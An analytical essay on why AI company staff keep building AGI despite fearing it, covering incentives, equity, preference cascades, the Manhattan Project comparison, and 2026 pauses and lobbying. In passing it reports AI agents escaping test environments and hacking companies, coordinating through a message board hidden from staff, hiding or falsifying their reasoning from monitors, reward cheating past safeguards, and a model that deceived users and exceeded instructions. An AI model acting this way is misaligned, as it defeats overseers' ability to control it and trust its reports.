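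Hardly anyone wants extinction to be likely. Whatever a worried person gains from being worried, their fear of death and love of their children give them reasons to hope they're wrong. Someone who builds AI, though, has many reasons to hope that their work is good for the world and few to hope that it isn't, so builders are more at risk of wishful thinking about whether their own work helps. But safety researchers at the companies and at nonprofits share a temptation that Ng doesn't mention. If the danger is great and their work reduces it, their work is among the most important in the world, so a researcher who believes their work helps can find a high p(doom) flattering.

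### Why a motive doesn't make a belief false

Kumar and colleagues say that critics of AI might be right despite having motives. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A heavy coffee drinker has a motive to dismiss a study of caffeine, but the study may still be bad. Similarly, Anthropic's staff would like to believe that Anthropic makes the world safer, but they would want to believe this even if it were true, so their motive doesn't show that they are wrong.

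A motive does reduce how much one can learn from a person's opinion, and a little probability shows by how much. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a company makes AI safer, then hears an employee say that it does. Let *a* be the probability that the employee would say this if it were true, and *b* the probability that they would say it if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's new estimate should be

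0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*).

| Employee | *a* | *b* | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unbiased | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Strongly biased | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Would say it whatever the truth | 100% | 100% | 40% |

When *a* and *b* are equal, the employee's opinion isn't evidence either way, so the estimate stays at 40%, where it started. Discovering that someone has a motive is a reason to ignore their assurance, not to believe the opposite. The same applies to a safety campaigner who says that the company is doing harm.

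Outsiders have more reason to rely on Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence than on his statement that it was trying its best, because the admission went against his interests. A loyal employee would praise the company's efforts in any case, but few companies would want their head of alignment science to announce that they had no such plan, especially before selling shares to the public.

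People can check an argument without knowing who made it or what that person earns. For example, they can check whether Chinese companies have enough chips to continue alone, or whether a year's delay would allow useful safety research. Ng says this is why he usually argues about a policy's effects rather than his opponents' motives. That is a good approach when the facts are available. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take an insider's word, and much of what they would need to know to judge whether a company makes AI safer, such as what it knows about its unreleased models, is still available only inside the company.

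## How do colleagues, money and the pleasure of the work keep people building?

People at frontier companies work with colleagues who made the same choice and hold shares that may make them rich, and many love the problems they work on. These influences can all keep someone building AGI whatever they believe about the danger, and some can do so even if that person reasons perfectly well.

### Who joins and who leaves

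A company can fill up with people who believe in its work even if nobody there ever changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers are evenly split between believers, who think a certain company makes AI safer, and doubters, who don't. If 40% of the believers and 5% of the doubters take jobs there, the company hires 200 believers and 25 doubters. If 2% of the believers and 20% of the doubters then leave each year, believers make up 96% of the remaining staff after five years. A new recruit may take the agreement of so many clever colleagues as strong evidence that the company makes AI safer, though the agreement comes entirely from who joined and who left.

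Anthropic seems to attract people who fear AI and trust the company. Newton (2026), whose fiancé works there, writes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that a sense of doom more often draws talent to Anthropic and gives its staff a purpose than drives them away. This would explain how a high p(doom) can be common at Anthropic even though few people there doubt that the company helps. OpenAI seems different. According to CTech, Coxon wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks human extinction by 2030 is a fantasy. But he writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that Coxon can presumably testify to views that are common, though not universal, at the two companies.

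Founders select themselves too. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book, that some people in 2015 already thought aligning a superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. In their account, the founders had mostly heard the arguments for doom but had somehow convinced themselves that things would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral, but anyone certain that AGI would kill everyone would have been unlikely to start a company to build it. That may be one reason so few builders put the risk anywhere near 95%.

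### Shares and silence

Yudkowsky and Soares put the salaries of OpenAI researchers at six to seven figures, and shares can be worth far more. Newton put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in September 2026. The Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the company's first day of public trading, in November. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the first valuation would have had just over $9 million on paper at the second.

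Employees usually have to earn their shares by staying, a process called vesting. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff get no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left two months short of that. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". At most technology companies, more shares vest every few months for several years, so an employee thinking of leaving can nearly always make more money by waiting a little longer. Shares that have already vested can make someone rich enough to quit, though they still give that person a reason to want the company to do well.

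High pay does more to keep people in the industry than to keep them at one company. A capability researcher who moves from one frontier company to another may lose little, but one who moves to a nonprofit could give up millions.

Money can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

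Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. This makes greed a less plausible explanation for what they do, but they still have a reason to want the company's share price to rise. A founder who hopes to pay for malaria treatment with Anthropic shares may find that motive harder to question than a wish for personal luxury, because it is admirable.

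### "Too sweet"

In 2015 the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian asked Geoffrey Hinton why he went on with AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not yet think that AI might soon threaten humanity's existence, so he wasn't weighing discovery against the risk of extinction. Still, few scientists have admitted so plainly that they would rather find something out than avoid the harm they expect from it.

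The work is absorbing partly because it gives quick results. A researcher can have an idea in the morning, train a small model overnight and learn the next day whether the idea helped. Whether AGI will be safe has no such quick answer, and managers aren't asking for one. Long hours make the question even easier to put off. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that major development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic can last for weeks, with some people working more than 90 hours a week. Someone who also sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day left for everything else. Whether people work these hours out of fascination or under pressure, they have little time for second thoughts.

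Good evidence about prestige is harder to find, because people seldom admit that they do something to be admired. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the pleasure of meeting important people who listen respectfully. They also suspect that around 2015 an executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. If they are right, voicing fear of AI brought prestige in some circles.

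Elon Musk has described a related wish, to be present when something enormous happens. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* real. Then he realised it was happening with or without him, and decided he would rather be "a participant" than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

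### Small tasks in a race already under way

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model. Some remove duplicate pages from the training data, some keep tens of thousands of chips running, and others write practice problems or build tools their colleagues use. None of these jobs looks dangerous. Someone who removes duplicate pages would do the same work if the model were going to be harmless.

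Each group can also leave the danger for another to deal with. The engineers who train a model may rely on the safety team to find its faults, the safety team may rely on executives to delay a release, and the executives may say that only a government can restrain their rivals. Everyone can do their own job conscientiously while nobody takes responsibility for deciding whether the company should build the model.

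In some organisations, dividing up the work hides its purpose from the people doing it. The women who operated the uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War learned to keep needles on dials within a certain range, and most had no idea that they were helping to make a bomb. AI staff know what their employers are trying to build, but they can't easily see how much their own task contributes to it.

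Someone in that position may simply accept the race. Coxon told TIME about colleagues who take it as given that "the whole race is happening" and try to do their own part of it safely. This resembles the replacement argument but is less deliberate, because someone who makes that argument has at least compared what happens if they stay with what happens if they leave. The colleagues Coxon described seem not to consider whether the race could be stopped.

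Executives may feel something similar. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of the companies are "desperate" because they see that they are a few years from building something they are scared of. He said they would like somebody to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe that this is possible. This belief can help make itself true, because if every executive is sure that an agreement will fail, none of them will try hard to negotiate one. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing evidently haven't given up.

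### Why 10% can sound normal

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that money and fatalism explain most of the builders' behaviour. They accept that an engineer might reason that the world will probably end anyway, so they may as well get rich first. But they think people who like game theory overrate such explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several others.

People get used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years is at least 10,000 times as high, and AI researchers discuss such figures casually. Yudkowsky and Soares point to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades in the mid-twentieth century accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than today's. The rate seemed low to them compared with the other dangers of surgery, and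 they treated each death as bad luck. In the 1980s, simple monitoring standards brought the rate down.

Founders also tend to be optimists, since pessimists seldom start companies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI executive who gives a 20% chance of disaster to a contractor who has never built a bridge and admits to a 20% chance of delays. Both admit some risk but have no experience to base the number on. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure would be far worse in AI than in other businesses, not that AI executives are unusually reckless.

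A third suggestion is that many builders don't quite believe their own warnings. They may find the argument that AI will cause human extinction convincing without expecting that they and their children will die. Yudkowsky and Soares point to an old remark that AI will most likely end the world but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime. The two see no grief or horror in the remark, and guess that people who talk this way want to sound visionary and unworried.

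That guess probably fits some people better than others. Coxon told the BBC that staff at the companies are "genuinely frightened" and that some have thought about buying rural property, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). People who consider such a move are clearly worried about more than how they sound. Rural property might help during a period of disorder, which was what they feared in the near term, but it offers no protection against a superintelligence that kills everyone. So even frightened people may be preparing for a disaster they can picture rather than the worst one they talk about. Coxon also said that most researchers still hope for progress against disease and mainly worry that something will go wrong first.

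Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing about China. They write that researchers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but that nobody said this when OpenAI began. That may be true, but the argument about a worse competitor was there from the start. Altman used it in a 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the competitor.

They suggest that none of this needs a special explanation, because people often do things that bring quick profit and acclaim when the harm is distant, complicated and easy to doubt. This persuasively explains why building AI isn't strange behaviour. But it applies equally to gambles that turned out well, so it can't show that this one will turn out badly.

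### How worry stays hidden

For years, talking about extinction from AI was embarrassing. Krueger testified that concern about it goes back decades, but Yudkowsky and Soares recall that as late as 2015, anyone who seriously predicted that superintelligence would destroy the world got puzzled looks. That same year, Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A young researcher could come to think the subject was silly without examining the arguments.

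The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people respond to social pressure by expressing a view they don't privately hold. He developed the theory partly to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. In his account, each person speaks out only after enough others have, and that number varies from person to person.

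The table adapts an example Kuran published in 1991. Here, ten researchers all think their company is moving too fast. Each number is how many colleagues must say so before that researcher will.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Second case | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

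In the first case, A speaks and nobody follows, because B and C are each waiting for two others, so A looks like a crank. In the second case, B needs only one person to go first, so B follows A. That is enough for C, then D, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. An outsider would think one company was content and the other in revolt, but their staff are equally worried, and the only difference is that B is slightly braver at one of them.

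Zvi Mowshowitz thought something like this happened in September 2026. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he called the response to Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", meaning that people revealed a view they already held once they saw others do so. Within hours, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all supported Coxon's account. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. paddo, who writes a technology blog, agrees with Mowshowitz and thinks this public agreement made news of the resignation spread so widely. By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, whereas Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post about leaving OpenAI in 2024.

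The speed of the replies supports this reading, because people rarely come to believe in a 10% chance of extinction in 83 minutes. But much of the worry was already public. Hubinger had given such warnings for years, and said in a 2022 talk that an AI might kill us if it thought it could. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the July letter. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki also warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

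Some people may also have been changing their minds. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, who wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He wrote this a few hours before Coxon's post, so he wasn't following Coxon, and if he meant it, his doubt was new and he hadn't been hiding it. Preference falsification best fits the unnamed executives who, according to Coxon, sound measured in public and express fear in private.

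The public's reaction needs a separate explanation. Lichtenberg points to what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) says that earlier warnings did not catch on, but that alarming incidents and technical breakthroughs had since made people more receptive. He adds that "fear sells". Both explanations are compatible with Mowshowitz's. The insiders may have been revealing what they already thought while the public was learning to worry, so the view count is weak evidence of how many people at the companies agreed with Coxon.

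In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing shares. But the question also covered concerns about accuracy or capability, so some may have kept quiet about ordinary product faults. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of frontier companies. The survey is therefore better evidence that money and reputation discourage dissent than that most builders secretly fear extinction.

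In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause in AI capability. If support is similarly high at frontier companies, employees who hear no objections there will probably conclude that their colleagues are content and that nobody would join them in refusing. Their fatalism about the race would then rest partly on a mistake about what their colleagues think.

### Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos

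Scientists have faced a similar decision before. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944. He hated the idea of using science to make such a weapon, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it.

That March Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He was shocked, because the Soviets were then allies, but he stayed. Late in the year his superior, James Chadwick, told him of intelligence reports that the Germans had given up their bomb programme. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, and said instead that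 he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished.

In 1985 Rotblat published an essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, about why other scientists had stayed. The reason he had heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait longer because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. He thought that all these scientists, who at least had a conscience about the matter, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

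He was writing forty years later, and a man who left may be too harsh on those who stayed. But some who stayed judged themselves in much the same way. Richard Feynman joined because of the German threat. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He said he "simply didn't think" while he was working hard on something exciting with people he liked.

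J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. Two years later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked as if it would work, and his opposition faded, although the bomb was no less destructive than before. Hinton used to quote Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had stopped quoting it.

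The Manhattan Project also suggests that interesting work, good colleagues and a shared goal can keep people building even when they don't expect to get rich. Its scientists earned ordinary salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb, yet nearly all of them carried on after the original reason for building it had gone.

Still, the comparison fails in some important ways. The physicists worked under military secrecy for a government at war. Rotblat couldn't explain his departure to the colleagues he left behind, so it had no chance of prompting a series of others, whereas Coxon explained himself publicly. AI researchers can also change employers freely, without the military accusing them of espionage.

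The danger is also different, because people who fear superintelligence mainly worry that it won't do what its designers intend. The bomb did what its designers intended, and their moral problem was what a government would do with it. The physicists did consider one way they might accidentally destroy the world, by igniting the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it couldn't happen. Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's 10% is over 30,000 times that limit, and no existing calculation could bring it down that far.

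The comparison is unfair to AI researchers in one respect. Rotblat's colleagues kept going after their only rival had dropped out, whereas the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic still face competition from Google and China.

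## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Someone trapped in a race and someone using the race as an excuse will give the same reasons for building AGI, so asking them won't tell us which is which. Their conduct might, because the two explanations predict different behavior when shares rise in value, when a model misbehaves, or when somebody proposes a law.

| If people build AGI mainly because | One would expect | This would count against it |
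|---|---|---|
| Their wishes distort their beliefs | Views that grow more favourable to building as their shares gain value, and new reasons when old ones fail | People with large stakes who turn against building, or who stop when their stated reason fails |
| They have ordinary priorities | People who admit the risk and name what they hope to gain | Refusal to wait when waiting would improve their own chances |
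| Rivals would build it anyway | Support for a binding slowdown that covers everyone, and action on it when somebody offers one | Efforts to block or weaken such a slowdown |
| They think the danger is manageable | Slowing down when new evidence of danger appears, whatever rivals do | Carrying on unchanged after a serious warning |

The ordinary-priorities explanation also predicts who will favor pacing. The earlier figures on delay suggest that young, healthy people lose the least by waiting. If builders are weighing their own lives and their families', young staff should favor pacing the most, and staff with old or sick relatives the least.

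Actions that require little sacrifice are poor tests of these explanations. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company is trapped by its rivals or is using them as an excuse. If 80% of trapped companies would endorse a letter about slowing down, and 60% of the others would too, an endorsement raises the outsider's estimate that the company is trapped from 50% to only 57%. Now suppose 40% of trapped companies would give up a year's revenue for a joint slowdown, and 5% of the others would. Seeing a company do that would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

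### A letter that cost little to sign

The employees' letter on pacing came out on July 28, 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped a locked test environment and also hacked another company, Modal Labs. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

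Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter, whose signers write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the race explanation in the builders' own words. But they asked only for the tools to slow automated AI development, and left open whether anyone should use them. Mowshowitz thinks this was wise, because people could sign without deciding that it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately.

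Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Amodei all signed. One of them resigned six weeks later and another runs Anthropic, so a signature evidently doesn't predict much about what a person will do.

The comments that some signers left are more revealing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) collects all 70 from the first day, and in many of them the signers blame competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no participant is willing to leave unilaterally. The signers otherwise disagree a good deal. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced.

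A few comments bear on motivated reasoning. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". She doesn't stay at Anthropic because she has a comfortable view of the danger. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". He was doubting whether his company helps, which is the belief that self-interest should protect most strongly. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, as people who find them for a living normally would, but now "kind of" wished they were harder.

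These people chose to comment, so they can't be treated as representative of their colleagues. Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's early signatures by its number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so if a large financial stake simply hid the danger, we wouldn't expect its staff to sign at the highest rate. But Anthropic also attracts people who are already worried. The Google DeepMind figure is too high, because some of the signers it includes work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

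Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 stayed anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably feared consequences at work, even though their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed the letter.

### Companies that paused alone

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026, so competition does not make it impossible for a company to slow down alone. In July, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. It paused again after another model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

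Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does. A company in that game should never pause first. But OpenAI paused first, days after Anthropic said it saw no need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. One would expect this of people who think the danger is manageable and have just learned that they were managing it badly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board the staff didn't know about.

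The pauses required little sacrifice, though. A company several months ahead of its rivals could pause for two weeks without losing its lead, and it had commercial reasons to make sure that its agents didn't attack anyone else. Nolan reports that on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. This suggests that the company's overall progress slowed very little, though the new training didn't necessarily break any promise, since a pause in reinforcement learning doesn't affect the earlier stages of training. Gizmodo (2026) accused the companies of giving "lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and deploying new models.

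OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing some training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

The lip service explanation fits Anthropic's conduct less well. On August 14 the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed at the start of September that it had slowed parts of its development and testing after its own incidents. It said it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off systems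 in which it tests models. A company that only wanted credit for caution would probably have announced the slowdown sooner.

None of these pauses was joint. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff at a company meeting in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. He later praised a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his chief scientist, for industry-wide limits on AI development. These statements fit the race explanation, but the real test would be whether companies accept a binding slowdown with reliable inspections, and no company has yet had to accept or refuse such an offer.

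### A product held back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who had signed the July letter, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

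OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the company probably didn't shelve the model for publicity. The decision also shows that safety staff can sometimes stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a purely commercial company might have shelved it too. A much better test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only in ways they would never notice. The delay was also short, since OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) lists it at the same price as Anthropic's best public model.

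A company can also hold back a release without slowing development. In August, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which it had no plans to offer to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data. A company could therefore sell nothing new for a year and still get closer to superintelligence, perhaps faster, since it would have more chips for its own research.

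### What Anthropic asked Congress for

A company that builds AGI only because its rivals do should want a law that restrains all of them. Amodei has repeatedly asked for one. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) describes a June essay in which he called for binding regulation and wrote that transparency was no longer enough.

In mid-October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Another article in The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic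 risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

A company's private requests are usually better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's published statements. The leak therefore counts against Anthropic, because the draft would have restrained the company less than Amodei's public statements might lead one to expect. The critics' charge is hard to dismiss as a matter of wording, since whether the government ever stops a model could depend on whether it can simply refuse permission or must convince a court that catastrophe is imminent.

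More charitably, the leaked draft may be weak because lobbyists write bills they think can pass, and a weak law might be the most that Congress would accept. It would still have bound Anthropic along with everyone else, which is more than a company hoping for no rules would propose. The principles Amodei published in November were stricter, with licensed testers and a government power to block training runs. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He may always have preferred this, or the criticism may have moved him. Anthropic's negotiations over the final text should be more informative than either document, because they will show which restrictions it gives up first and which it will spend money to keep.

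Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Selling shares while warning of disaster

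Anthropic filed confidentially for its public listing in June. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called for a global pause in AI development the same month. The Next Web treats warnings combined with bigger models and share offerings as a pattern at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) gives an example from the start of September. Around the time it disclosed its training pauses, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models, partly to answer complaints that the earlier ones cost too much and refused too many requests. OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely, although the model had reached the company's "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks. It planned to limit Astra's most powerful cyberattack abilities to trusted testers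 at first.

Going public doesn't tell the explanations apart, although it looks hypocritical for a company that fears AGI. A company that felt trapped in a race would sell shares to pay for chips, and founders who wanted to be rich would sell them too. The listing matters more for its effect on later decisions, because public shareholders can object to a costly pause and employees can see every day how much a fall in the share price would cost them.

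If the prospect of money were influencing Anthropic's stated views, its support for a pause should have weakened as the listing approached and stayed weak afterwards. Amodei did reject a pause in November, the month of the listing, but he sounded more open to a global one in December, when the shares were already trading. We can't infer a trend from so few statements by one company.

One argument from 2026 does look like a convenient new reason. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They acknowledge that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. If they are right, a company can improve safety by building the more powerful models it already wanted to build. The argument is worth checking carefully for that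 reason, but it may still be true, and test results could settle part of it.

### What staff fear about unreleased models

Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think researchers will find a solution. Others want the companies to keep such models for internal use, or to stop training new ones.

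They have specific reasons. Models trained with rewards get better at earning them by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning instead. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

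Multiple employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a fair reply to employees who want the company to do only that.

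The article is some evidence against the idea that money blinds people to danger. Most of these employees presumably own shares in their employers, yet they are telling a journalist that the next products may be unsafe to sell. But the story could either lower the share price, because the company can't release its best work, or raise it, because the technology sounds extraordinary. The article is strong evidence that some people at both companies are seriously alarmed, but weak evidence of how many, because people who talk to reporters about safety are more likely to be worried than those who don't.

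### Do people with more at stake worry less?

If owning more shares made people less able to see the danger, senior employees should worry less than junior ones, because they generally own more. But Marks says senior staff worry more, and the July letter gives his claim some support. Amodei and at least four of his co-founders had signed it, compared with about one in ten of Anthropic's staff. However, Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people, which would produce the same pattern even if senior staff were no more worried.

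Marks's remark is one insider's impression, and it could be true for reasons unrelated to money. Anthropic's early employees joined when only a worried minority took extinction seriously, and early employees tend to become senior ones. Senior staff may also see more of what unreleased models can do, and they have less to fear from speaking openly.

His remark seems to clash with what Mills heard about executives. This may be partly because senior researchers and executives are different people. But both accounts could also be true of one person, who believes that AI might kill everyone and is too confident that their own company can handle it. A large stake could encourage that confidence. So could seniority, because people with more influence find it easier to believe, sometimes correctly, that their presence improves the outcome. Marks's observation is therefore good evidence against the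 simple claim that owning shares stops people from seeing the danger, but almost no evidence about whether it distorts their belief that building AGI helps.

Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is a more direct test. Someone who only wanted to leave could have waited two more months for them to vest, so his timing suggests that he felt urgency or wanted to speak without that stake. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Someone inventing a scandal for attention would probably have made a stronger accusation.

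But Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. Their value is not publicly known, and giving up one fortune is easier for someone who already has another. His criticism of OpenAI could only hurt the value of those shares, which makes it somewhat more believable, but his criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, could have helped it. The larger problem is that he is a single case, and he became famous because he left. An employee who had the same doubts in September, waited for the shares and then stopped having doubts would have attracted no attention.

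### Following the same people over time

Insiders' access to secret models makes all of these comparisons harder. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic on a model that nobody outside the company could buy. The run used 31 million tokens (the pieces of words that AI models read and write) in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous consumer plan allows in that time. People who see such things may have good reasons to become more worried than the public, but their shares were also rising in value during 2026. Suppose that what an employee saw raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 18%, and that having more money at stake then lowered it to 15%. An outsider would see a richer employee who had become more worried, and would wrongly conclude that money had no effect.

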